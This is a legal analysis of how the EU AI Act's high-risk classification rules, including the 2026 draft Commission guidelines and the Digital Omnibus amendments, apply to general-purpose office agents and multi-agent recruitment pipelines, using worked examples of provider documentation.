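# How high-risk AI rules apply to general-purpose agents

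## What do use-case rules regulate, and what is a general agent?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI systems. Broadly, these are systems meant for uses in which an error or a bias could harm a person's health or deprive them of a job, a loan or a residence permit. Rules of this kind are use-case rules, which attach duties to a purpose and apply to software when its maker offers it for that purpose.

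A general agent is a program, built on a large AI model, that plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a payment system. It has a definite use only once a customer connects it to some tools and someone types in a request, perhaps weeks after the sale, and the next request may be for something different. Regulators and the companies that sell agents therefore have to work out how rules that list specific uses apply to a product with no fixed use.

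### The same software under different duties

The Act regulates software that infers emotions from people's faces according to how it is used. Article 5, as amended, bans such software in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A shop that uses it on customers falls outside the ban, but the software is still high-risk because emotion recognition is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). Under the same list, a bank's system that uses account data to score customers' creditworthiness is high-risk, while one that uses the data to detect financial fraud is not.

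Legislators who regulate by use do not have to guess which technique will dominate in ten years. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance study for companies that build agents, reads the Act's technology-neutral definition of an AI system as a deliberate choice, made so that the legislature would not have to update it constantly. This approach also keeps burdens off harmless uses, so a courier firm with software that spots mislabelled parcels avoids the paperwork required of a firm whose software ranks job applicants. But the law then depends on somebody stating in advance what the software is for.

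### How the Act is organised

The Act covers AI systems and the general-purpose models inside some of them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It pursues explicit or implicit objectives by inferring from its input what to produce, such as predictions, text, recommendations, or decisions, and these outputs can affect physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems.

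A general-purpose AI system is an AI system that is based on a GPAI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. Under the European Commission's *Recital 100*, a system counts as general-purpose when the model inside it gives it this capability. A tool that uses a language model only to rank CVs is therefore an AI system but not a general-purpose one.

The duties of companies and people depend on their role. A provider develops a system or a GPAI model, or has someone else develop it, and brings it to market under its own name or trademark, for money or free. A company that puts a system into service under its own name is also a provider. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. These roles can change after a sale.

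*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview page, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Legislators added the ninth in 2026, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Most AI systems are in the bottom level, where they pose little or no risk and carry few duties.

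The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways a system can be classed as high-risk, the category just below the bans. One is through Annex I, a list of EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law must require an independent body to assess the product before sale.

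The EU narrowed this route in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Recital 7 excludes components that only assist users, automate work or add convenience. An assistant in a lift's control panel that looks up manuals for technicians would normally fall outside the definition, as long as its failure endangers nobody. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where sectoral law, rather than the AI Act, sets almost all the requirements.

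The route through Annex III matters more for office software. Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services, including credit, life and health insurance, public benefits and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

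Point 4(a), on employment, covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work within a listed use.

A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before putting the system on the market, its provider must show compliance through a procedure called conformity assessment.

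The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. They cover systems that talk to people or generate content that people might mistake for human work. A customer-service chatbot can be subject to Article 50 and have no other significant duties.

Chapter V sets separate rules for GPAI models, based on their capability rather than their use. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the many products built on a model, have extra duties. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) or if the Commission designates it.

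### Where the method comes from

EU product law has worked this way for decades. A manufacturer decides what a product is for, designs it for that use, assesses it against the legal requirements, affixes the CE mark that declares conformity, and only then sells it. The Commission explains the system in its *Blue Guide*, which was first published in 2000 and revised in 2014, 2016 and 2022, according to the law firm CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*. For example, the maker of a medical device names its purpose, and EU law uses that purpose to set the device's risk class and weighs its dangers against its benefits in normal use.

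Legislators carried this idea into the AI Act as "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines it as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Companies following the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a short checklist, first establish whether they have an AI system, then identify its intended purpose, and only then turn to Annex I and Annex III.

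Like other product law, the Act does not assume that buyers follow the manual. It takes into account reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. But it still assumes that a maker can describe its product's main use. A lift, for example, will still carry people between floors ten years after its assessment. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* points out that the concept of intended purpose is a poor fit for systems such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, which have no specific purpose. Much of the Act's burden on agents depends on how regulators interpret a provider's very broad stated purpose.

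### What a general agent consists of

Considering an agent's parts separately is useful because the law may apply to the whole agent or to particular parts, and different companies often supply those parts.

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which on its own only turns input text into output text. The agent's maker writes standing instructions that the model receives with every request, covering the agent's role, its limits and the tone of its letters. Customers can often add their own. Tools are outside software that the agent can operate, such as a search engine, a calendar, a payroll database or an email account. Memory holds what the agent needs beyond a single exchange, such as notes on a half-finished task or a user's preferences. Permissions set what the agent may do with each tool. For example, it may be allowed to read a mailbox but not send from it,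 or to book a flight only below a certain price.

Orchestration is the software that connects these parts. It gathers the user's request, the instructions, the relevant memory and a description of the available tools, and passes them to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, in a format that software can process. The orchestration software checks the permissions, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. This cycle repeats until the task is complete or it reaches a limit. In larger systems, the orchestration software also assigns parts of a task to other agents.

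Nannini and colleagues describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, executes intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. They identify tools as the main difference between an agent and a language model on its own. They also argue that an agent's internal design is a poor guide to its legal position, since the great majority of agents are built as a language model that calls tools. In their analysis, an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the kind of outside actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect.

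Their survey of common agents supports this. Its recruitment and sales agents both connect to a calendar, email and a database, which holds applicants for one and customers for the other. The recruitment agent is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, whereas the sales agent mainly has to comply with transparency, data protection and platform rules. An accounting agent that processes invoices is not on the Annex III list either, unless someone uses it to assess creditworthiness.

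### One office agent, several tasks

Suppose a model company licenses a foundation model (a GPAI model in the Act's terms). An agent company builds an office agent on it and sells the agent under its own name. An employer buys the agent and connects it to the mailbox that receives job applications and to a calendar tool from a fourth company. A recruiter then asks the agent to rank 200 applicants and send the rejections.

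On these facts, the model company is the provider of a GPAI model, the agent company is the provider of a general-purpose AI system, and the employer is a deployer. The same agent could also have worked on a colleague's trip to Lisbon that morning. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples that accompanies its draft guidelines on classification, covers systems that each do only one of these employment tasks.

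| Task | What the agent connects to | What it produces | Commission's draft view of a system built only for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a business trip | Travel sites, calendar, company travel rules | Suggested flights and hotels | Outside Annex III |
| Schedule interviews | Calendar, applicants' available times | Proposed time slots and reminders | Within Annex III, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
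| Acknowledge applications | Applicant mailbox | Personalised emails | Within Annex III, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Rank applicants | Applicant mailbox, job description | An ordered list of people | High-risk |

The model and the orchestration software are identical in every row. The trip and the ranking use different connections, so a careful employer could keep the agent away from recruitment by never linking it to the applicant mailbox. But connections do not always separate exempt tasks from high-risk ones. An agent that can read the mailbox and send from it has all the access it needs to acknowledge 200 applications or to reject 200 people, and only the recruiter's instruction determines whether its task is exempt or high-risk. The Commission's examples also assume that the provider built each system for one job, which the agent company did not do.

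### Agents have no legal category of their own

The European Commission's position, given in its question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, is that agents are not a separate category under the Act. The term has no legal definition, people use it loosely for different kinds of software, and the existing definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model already cover agents. An agent typically contains at least one GPAI model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply.

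The office agent readily fits the definition of an AI system. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists seven elements that the Commission finds in that definition, and the agent shows at least six. It runs on servers (machine operation), works through the applications without asking about each one (autonomy), pursues the goal in the recruiter's request (objectives), infers a ranking (inference and outputs), and changes the outside world when it sends an email (interaction with an environment). The seventh element, adaptiveness, is optional, since a system "may" show it under Article 3(1).

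Other rules matter even for an agent that is not high-risk. Its maker may have to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, because Article 5 bans both. Article 50 applies if the agent is meant to deal with people or to generate content. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk.

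In the same answer, the European Commission calls its considerations on agents "only preliminary". It is still monitoring developments and has put out a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. The online answer does not bind courts or national authorities. It shows that the Commission considers agents covered by the Act, but it leaves open when a given agent becomes high-risk, which is the harder question for the employer and the agent company.

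The statute has nonetheless mentioned agentic AI since July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes that independent assessment bodies use to state which kinds of AI they are competent to examine. One code covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". Another covers systems based on GPAI models, which include most agents on sale. The annex does not define agentic AI, and an assessment body could reasonably put the office agent under either code.

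### What applies now, and what applies later

The Digital Omnibus also changed the timetable because, according to recital 2, technical standards for high-risk systems, national authorities and assessment procedures were all late. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date of adoption. That cannot be right, because the Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

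| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties (Article 50); enforcement of these, the bans and the GPAI rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; end of the grace period for labelling AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

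These dates match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the last three rows also appear in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in the amended Articles 111 and 113. The Omnibus did not change the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which also applies to Article 50. The grace period covered only providers whose content-generating systems were on the market before that date. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III, which were due to start on the same day, by sixteen months, and those for Annex I by a year.

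So if a recruiter has the agent rank 200 applicants in December 2026, the employer has no high-risk duty under the Act. Other law already applies to the task. Nannini and colleagues point to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing.

The agent company may also benefit from a transitional rule in Article 111. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new duties start comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This could exempt a stable product for years, but it helps a company much less if it replaces the underlying model every few months. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

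## When is a general agent high-risk?

The agent company has to classify its office agent before selling it, so it can only go by what it built the agent for and how it plans to sell it. That is usually enough for a product with one use, but the classification of a product that can do almost any desk job depends heavily on how the company words its documents.

The main guide to the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026 in three parts covering general principles, Annex I and Annex III. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Regulators will probably still start from the guidelines. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, calls the draft the most informative benchmark for administrative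 practice at present.

### How the intended-purpose test works

The provider starts with what it has said about its product. Article 3(12) names instructions, sales material and other documents, and the European Commission adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies in paragraph 12 of the draft. The word "statements" in Article 3(12) is open-ended and probably covers what a salesperson promises a customer during a demonstration.

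The provider then compares that purpose with the uses in Annex III, and a single match can be enough. Where a listed use involves evaluating people, the European Commission takes the view in paragraph 72 that the use counts whether it is the system's only purpose or one of several. So an agent sold for planning trips, filing invoices and ranking job applicants is high-risk because of the ranking, unless the Article 6(3) filter exempts it. The ranking matches the recruitment use because paragraph 249 includes ranking in the "selection" of candidates. Under paragraph 254, the ranking need not decide who gets the job, as long as it appreciably influences the decision.

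A system can be high-risk under Annex III before anyone uses it for a listed purpose. Under paragraph 78, the provider assesses the intended use before putting the system on the market, and a high-risk system must already comply at that point. A CV-ranking program is therefore high-risk even if nobody has bought it. In paragraph 77, the European Commission equates "intended to be used", the phrase that appears throughout Annex III, with the intended purpose as the provider defines it. If that purpose does not include a listed use, the system cannot be high-risk under Annex III.

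Technical ability alone does not make a system high-risk either. The draft gives the example of software that compares bids for a contract. The software might be "theoretically capable" of judging a self-employed bidder, but that does not make it high-risk unless it in effect selects or excludes the person instead of the bid. In another example, a system on a border authority's patrol vessel is outside Annex III if it detects people in the water only to avoid hitting them, but a system with the same sensors is inside if it alerts officers to intercept those people.

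Human review does not change the classification, according to *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. A recruiter who checks the agent's ranking before rejecting anyone is still using it to evaluate candidates. The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status. Human review can also help a provider show that a task is narrow enough for the filter, but it is not enough on its own.

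Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, and Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that it does not in itself count towards classification. It matters later, when the provider of a system that is already high-risk plans for how customers might misapply it. For example, the provider of a program for grading language tests in hiring should anticipate that an employer might also run the letters of its existing staff through it.

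This distinction can determine whether a general agent is high-risk, even though the agent can do the same things either way. If ranking applicants is part of the office agent's purpose, the agent is high-risk and its provider has the full set of duties. If ranking is misuse, the agent may not be high-risk, and then the duty to plan for misuse does not apply, because it covers only high-risk systems.

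### Products offered for everything

The European Commission addresses this problem in paragraphs 10 to 12 of the general principles. Paragraph 10 restates the definition of intended purpose and adds that the purpose also matters when assessing whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the system's envisaged use and functions unambiguously. If they intend it for many contexts, they should describe those contexts so that it is possible to see whether any of them is high-risk. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* concludes that the wording of a provider's materials affects whether its product is high-risk.

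Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems. If a provider's documents present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote the excluded use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

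DLA Piper (2026) describes the effect as a presumption that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider has taken clear and coherent steps to exclude them in all the relevant documents. The firm thinks this "may set a high bar". A clause in the terms, the usual way of limiting liability, no longer works by itself. Wilson Sonsini likewise warns that broad disclaimers and generic contractual exclusions will not keep a product out of the high-risk class.

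Paragraph 12 is unclear about whether a high-risk use must be foreseeable for the presumption to apply. The Commission writes that the presumption applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) treats foreseeability as a second condition, so a system is high-risk only if its provider has not excluded a high-risk use and that use is foreseeable. But "in particular" normally introduces the clearest example of a rule, not an extra condition. Both readings give the same result for ranking job applicants, a foreseeable use of an agent with access to a company's mail. They could give different results for assessing asylum claims. An office agent sold to private firms would not be high-risk on that ground under Jones Day's reading, but under a literal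 reading its provider would have to exclude asylum work too.

### Three versions of the agent company's documents

Suppose the agent company could describe the same office agent in three ways.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales page | "For any office task" | Features a recruiter who shortlists applicants with the agent | Offers help with letters, travel, invoices and meetings; rules out hiring, staff appraisal and credit checks |
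| Terms of service | No limits | Exclude all high-risk uses | List the same exclusions |
| Instructions and technical documentation | Describe functions, no limits | Describe functions, no limits | List the same exclusions and explain how to keep the agent away from applicants' files |
| Result under the draft | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |

Version A is high-risk because the company says it can do a wide range of tasks and sets no limits on its use. Sorting job applications is an office task, and the company can easily foresee that customers will want the agent to do it. The agent would be high-risk from its first day on sale even if every customer used it only to book train tickets.

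Version B is the case the Commission had in mind when it wrote about bare exclusions. The terms forbid shortlisting, but the sales page advertises it, so a customer who has seen the page will reasonably conclude that the agent is meant for shortlisting. The exclusion doesn't help the company, and it even makes the company's position slightly worse because it shows that the company knew the use was high-risk.

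Version C keeps the agent out of the high-risk class, provided the exclusions cover every Annex III use that the company's customers could be expected to try. Writing that list takes some care, because the draft's employment chapter also covers systems that monitor or evaluate staff, such as software that rates workers on their deliveries per hour. An office agent that scores support staff on the tickets they close each week would be covered too. The European Commission exempts a system that drafts job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications, but treats one that works out the necessary qualifications itself as high-risk. An ordinary office manager could not learn these distinctions from the phrase "No unlawful or high-risk use".

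Some job-related uses may fall outside the list. According to the draft, point 4(a) does not cover an applicant's use of the agent to adapt a CV to a vacancy, because the applicant controls that use and the employer has no part in it.

A single careless document or demonstration could turn Version C into Version B. The marketing team might publish an interview with a customer who uses the agent for hiring, or a salesperson might show it sorting CVs at a trade fair. The company would have to check its blog posts, demonstration videos and template prompts as carefully as its contract.

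If the recruiter ignores the exclusions and has the Version C agent rank 200 applicants, the agent company's classification does not change, because the ranking is outside the purpose the company defined. But the request may shift a provider's duties to the employer.

### Does paragraph 12 fit the Act?

Version B fits Article 3(12) closely because the definition there includes sales material and the Commission is only requiring providers to read their own documents together.

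The argument for Version A rests on the ordinary meaning of words. A company that offers an agent for any office task has offered it for ranking applicants. If the law ignored such claims, a company that sells a CV-ranking program and describes it accurately would have the full duties, while a competitor whose general agent ranks CVs just as well would avoid them by describing its product less precisely.

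The objection is that Article 3(12) refers to "the specific context and conditions of use, as specified" by the provider, and "any office task" specifies no context. Under paragraph 12, a provider's failure to exclude a use has the same effect as naming it. The word "deemed" suggests a legal fiction, in which the law treats something as true whether or not it is. Guidelines that interpret the law cannot add a fiction that the EU's legislators did not enact. Paragraph 77 strengthens the objection, because under it the provider defines the purpose.

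The two paragraphs are compatible if a provider can define a purpose by claiming breadth and setting no limits. That is plausible for Version A, but much less so for a company that makes no claim of breadth and only lists functions, such as reading mail, drafting replies and booking meetings. Paragraph 12, as worded, requires both a broad presentation and a lack of limits, so it may not cover this company. But the company would be taking a risk, since paragraph 11 calls for a description that leaves no ambiguity about scope.

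Foreseeability causes a smaller difficulty. The Act uses it to define misuse, which falls outside the intended purpose, while paragraph 12 uses it as a reason to include a use in that purpose. The best answer is that in paragraph 12, foreseeability is evidence of what a sweeping claim covers. A buyer who reads "any office task" thinks of the tasks offices actually have.

Paragraph 12 mentions only documents, but elsewhere in the draft the European Commission also considers the product's behaviour. Under paragraph 437, a general-purpose chatbot does not count as a system intended to influence elections if it has sufficient safeguards, such as telling users that it cannot give voting advice. If the same approach applied to employment, an agent that declined to rank applicants would give its provider better evidence of the agent's intended purpose than any contract clause. It would also protect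 applicants better, since recruiters cannot overlook a refusal as they can the terms of service.

Paragraph 12 must also fit Article 25(1)(c), under which a customer or other third party takes on a provider's duties by changing the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk. The legislators therefore expected some general-purpose systems to start outside the high-risk class. Paragraph 12 leaves out Version C, and an employer that overrides Version C's exclusions is a natural example of what Article 25(1)(c) describes. If paragraph 12 covered all general-purpose systems, the quoted words would have no effect.

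The provision even gives the Commission's reading some support. A customer can change a product's purpose only if that purpose did not already include the new use. If "any office task" did not include ranking applicants, a single request from a recruiter could make the employer the provider of a system that it cannot inspect or retrain. On the Commission's reading, the provider's duties stay with the company that marketed the agent for any office task.

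Article 25(2) is harder to reconcile with paragraph 12. It requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one unless the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This implies that a system can be outside the high-risk category even if its provider sets no such limit. A defender of paragraph 12 could reply that this applies only to narrow products, such as invoice software whose maker never thought about hiring, but Article 25(1)(c) expressly names general-purpose systems, and Article 25(2) sets no different default for them.

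Article 75(2) supports the Commission's position. As adopted in 2024, it covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If national authorities suspect that such a system breaks the Act's requirements, they must work with the Commission's AI Office. The legislators would have had little reason to single out these systems if their providers could never owe high-risk duties.

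The text firmly supports the result for Version B and supports the result for Version A reasonably well. The reading is weakest if an authority applies it to a provider that has said nothing about high-risk uses, and a court might well reject it in that case.

### The Council's proposal of 2022

EU governments once tried to answer this question in the Act itself. The Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, adopted its position on the draft law on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Articles 4a to 4c of that text covered general-purpose AI systems. Article 4b would have required a general-purpose system to meet the high-risk requirements if it could be used as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The Commission would first have adapted those requirements to general-purpose systems through implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under a law.

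Article 4c exempted a provider from these duties if the provider explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the system's instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if the provider had sufficient reasons to think people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse on the market had to take proportionate steps to prevent more of it.

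Under the Council's text, Version A of the office agent would have come under adapted requirements, rather than the ordinary ones that apply under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines. Version C's exclusion might also have failed under the Council's text if the agent company could see from support requests that recruiters kept asking for rankings, and the company would have had to act. Paragraph 12 contains no such duty, so a provider with consistent documents can keep its classification even if it sees customers ignoring them. Version B's exclusion would probably have failed under both texts, because a company that advertises shortlisting does not exclude it in good faith.

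Critics objected to the Council's approach from opposite sides. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, and dozens of signatories argued in an April 2023 brief that developers of general-purpose AI should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. They feared that the duties would fall on smaller companies further down the chain, which could not inspect or repair the models. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), the legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer objected that providers would have to manage the risks of every possible high-risk use, which they considered practically impossible. They wanted the law to focus on concrete high-risk applications instead.

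Both criticisms also bear on paragraph 12. It partly meets AI Now's concern by requiring coherent documents, so a disclaimer alone no longer works. But a provider that follows the rule carefully can still pass the problem to its customers. The scholars' objection applies to any provider that keeps Version A, since it would have to show compliance for recruitment, credit, education and every other listed use that its slogan covers. Few companies would choose to do that, so most agent companies will probably move towards Version C.

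The negotiators dropped Articles 4a to 4c. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of foundation models, and the final Act likewise regulates general-purpose AI at the level of the model. The European Parliament's research note on the Act's implementation lists the chapter on GPAI models among the Council and Parliament's changes to the Commission's 2021 proposal. For general-purpose systems, the legislators left only the ordinary definition of intended purpose and a few mentions, including in Articles 25 and 75.

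Opponents of paragraph 12 can point out that the legislators considered and dropped a rule under which general-purpose systems had high-risk duties unless their providers excluded high-risk uses. The Commission now proposes something similar in guidelines, without the adapted requirements that were meant to make the rule workable. The Commission's defenders can answer that the Council's rule depended on what a system could be used for, while paragraph 12 depends on how its provider presents it, which Article 3(12) has always covered. That answer is sound for companies that advertise broadly, but weaker for those that only fail to exclude high-risk uses, because for them the two rules are nearly the same.

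### What vendors' own policies allow

The documents the Commission would examine include usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a product. The policies of two large vendors suggest that many general agents are closer to Version A or B than to Version C.

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Those areas include employment, education, credit, insurance, migration and law enforcement, and they largely match the areas listed in Annex III. Anthropic's usage policy of June 2024 classed CV screening and hiring tools as high-risk uses and allowed them if a qualified professional reviewed the results. In September 2025 the company limited that requirement to consumer-facing uses.

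Both companies' policies allowed use in recruitment, subject to conditions that mostly concerned human review. Under the draft guidelines, human review does not affect whether a purpose is high-risk. A regulator could therefore treat such a policy as evidence that the provider foresaw and accepted the use of its system for hiring decisions.

That evidence is not conclusive. Vendors write these policies for customers worldwide, mainly to prevent harm, and they can add stricter terms for Europe. But a European exclusion would hardly be coherent with a general policy that permits the same use, and paragraph 12 requires coherence across all materials. DLA Piper also notes that many general-purpose providers explicitly advertise uses in human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decision-making. To follow Version C, a vendor would have to rewrite both its policy and its sales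 pages, and give up some customers.

### The guidelines are still a draft

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft came more than three months late. The Commission later extended the consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July. Borak (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that business groups saw legal uncertainties in the draft and feared it would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

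For general agents, that fear is partly justified. Under paragraph 12, a provider that keeps marketing its agent broadly with a standard disclaimer has a high-risk product. The provider can avoid this at little direct cost by rewriting its documents, but only if it also stops selling the agent for the excluded work. The groups' complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because the draft does not explain how the rules apply to a provider with neutral documents, or whether technical safeguards count outside the election example.

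In late November 2026 the guidelines were still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but SRD Rechtsanwälte finds no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, though Secure Privacy advises any company that departs from them to record its reasons in a file for the authorities. If the Commission finishes by the end of December, agent companies will have about eleven months to revise their documents before the duties for recruitment systems begin on 2 December 2027.

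## How are agents made of several components classified?

Many companies build an agent as a team, in which orchestration software passes a job between several smaller agents that each do one part of it. A part can look harmless by itself, so if the law classified every part separately, a company could keep a ranking system out of the high-risk class by splitting it up. The draft classification guidelines therefore include a rule on when several parts count as one system. That rule also limits the Article 6(3) filter, which exempts minor tasks.

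### When several parts count as one system

Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if they belong to a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". A part that would be exempt alone loses its exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of a decision in a high-risk use. Under recital 53 of the Act, a system has no material influence on a human or automated decision if it does not affect the decision's substance, and therefore its outcome.

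The paragraph also covers agents that work through linked actions, such as when one agent takes notes on job applications and passes them to another that scores them. For agents, the Commission adds the condition that the linked actions must together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

Under paragraph 76, which limits the rule, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still be exempt if it is "genuinely separable" from that system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of someone's case. A function is outside the high-risk rules altogether if it is separable, the company puts it into service independently, and it contributes nothing to a high-risk purpose. An example would be a room-booking agent that the whole office uses, including recruiters.

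The draft does not define "genuinely separable". A regulator could reasonably ask whether the function still works when the other components are switched off, and whether its output goes back into the assessment. Separate contracts or brand names should matter little, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by signing more contracts.

### The filter for minor tasks

The filter applies to systems that fall within an Annex III use but meet at least one of four conditions. The examples of exempt systems below come from the draft.

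| Condition in Article 6(3) | Exempt example | What would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Scoring or ranking the applicants |
| (b) Improves the result of completed human work | Flags errors or contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different result |
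| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Audits past hiring decisions for inconsistencies, using anonymised data | Evaluating the recruiters who made the decisions |
| (d) Preparatory task | Gives an official the legal provisions that apply to a type of benefit claim | Recommending an outcome for a particular claim |

A provider that meets one of the conditions does not have to show separately that its system is low-risk. But the European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

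A system that ranks job applicants cannot use the filter, because Article 6(3) excludes any system that profiles people. The Act uses the General Data Protection Regulation's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A program that uses people's CVs to estimate how well they would do a job therefore profiles them, while one that sorts them by age or height does not necessarily do so.

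The provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. Before selling the system, it must record the intended purpose, why the system falls within Annex III, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus to drop this requirement, but the European Union kept it, and recital 22 describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

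The Omnibus shortened the database entry, so providers no longer have to submit a summary of their grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is on sale. Although the Commission encourages buyers to consult the database, an employer that does so will now see which condition the provider claims but not the argument for it. National authorities can still demand the full assessment. If they think a provider has misused the filter, Article 80 allows them to evaluate the system and order the provider to comply, and they can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

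Paragraph 90 of the draft makes the filter harder to apply to agents. It excludes from the filter any component whose outputs, combined with those of other components, materially influence a decision, which is consistent with paragraph 75. But it also excludes any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would exclude every component of an agent, even one that only sends receipts.

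That reading conflicts with paragraph 76, which allows the filter for separable functions, and with Article 6(3), where profiling is the only exclusion. Paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, but the reference should almost certainly be to paragraph 75. Paragraph 90 is most likely a careless summary of paragraph 75 that leaves out the condition of an intended high-risk purpose. The Commission could fix this with a few words in the final version.

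### A recruitment pipeline with four agents

Suppose the agent company also sells a recruitment package of four agents. The extraction agent copies names, degrees and dates from CVs into a database. The summary agent writes a few lines about each applicant. The ranking agent orders the applicants against the job description, and the booking agent arranges interviews.

| Agent | Alone | All four linked | Without the ranking agent |
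|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Exempt | High-risk, as part of the whole | Exempt |
| Summary | Exempt if purely descriptive, otherwise high-risk | High-risk, as part of the whole | Exempt if purely descriptive, otherwise high-risk |
| Ranking | High-risk | High-risk | – |
| Booking | Exempt | Exempt only if separable | Exempt |

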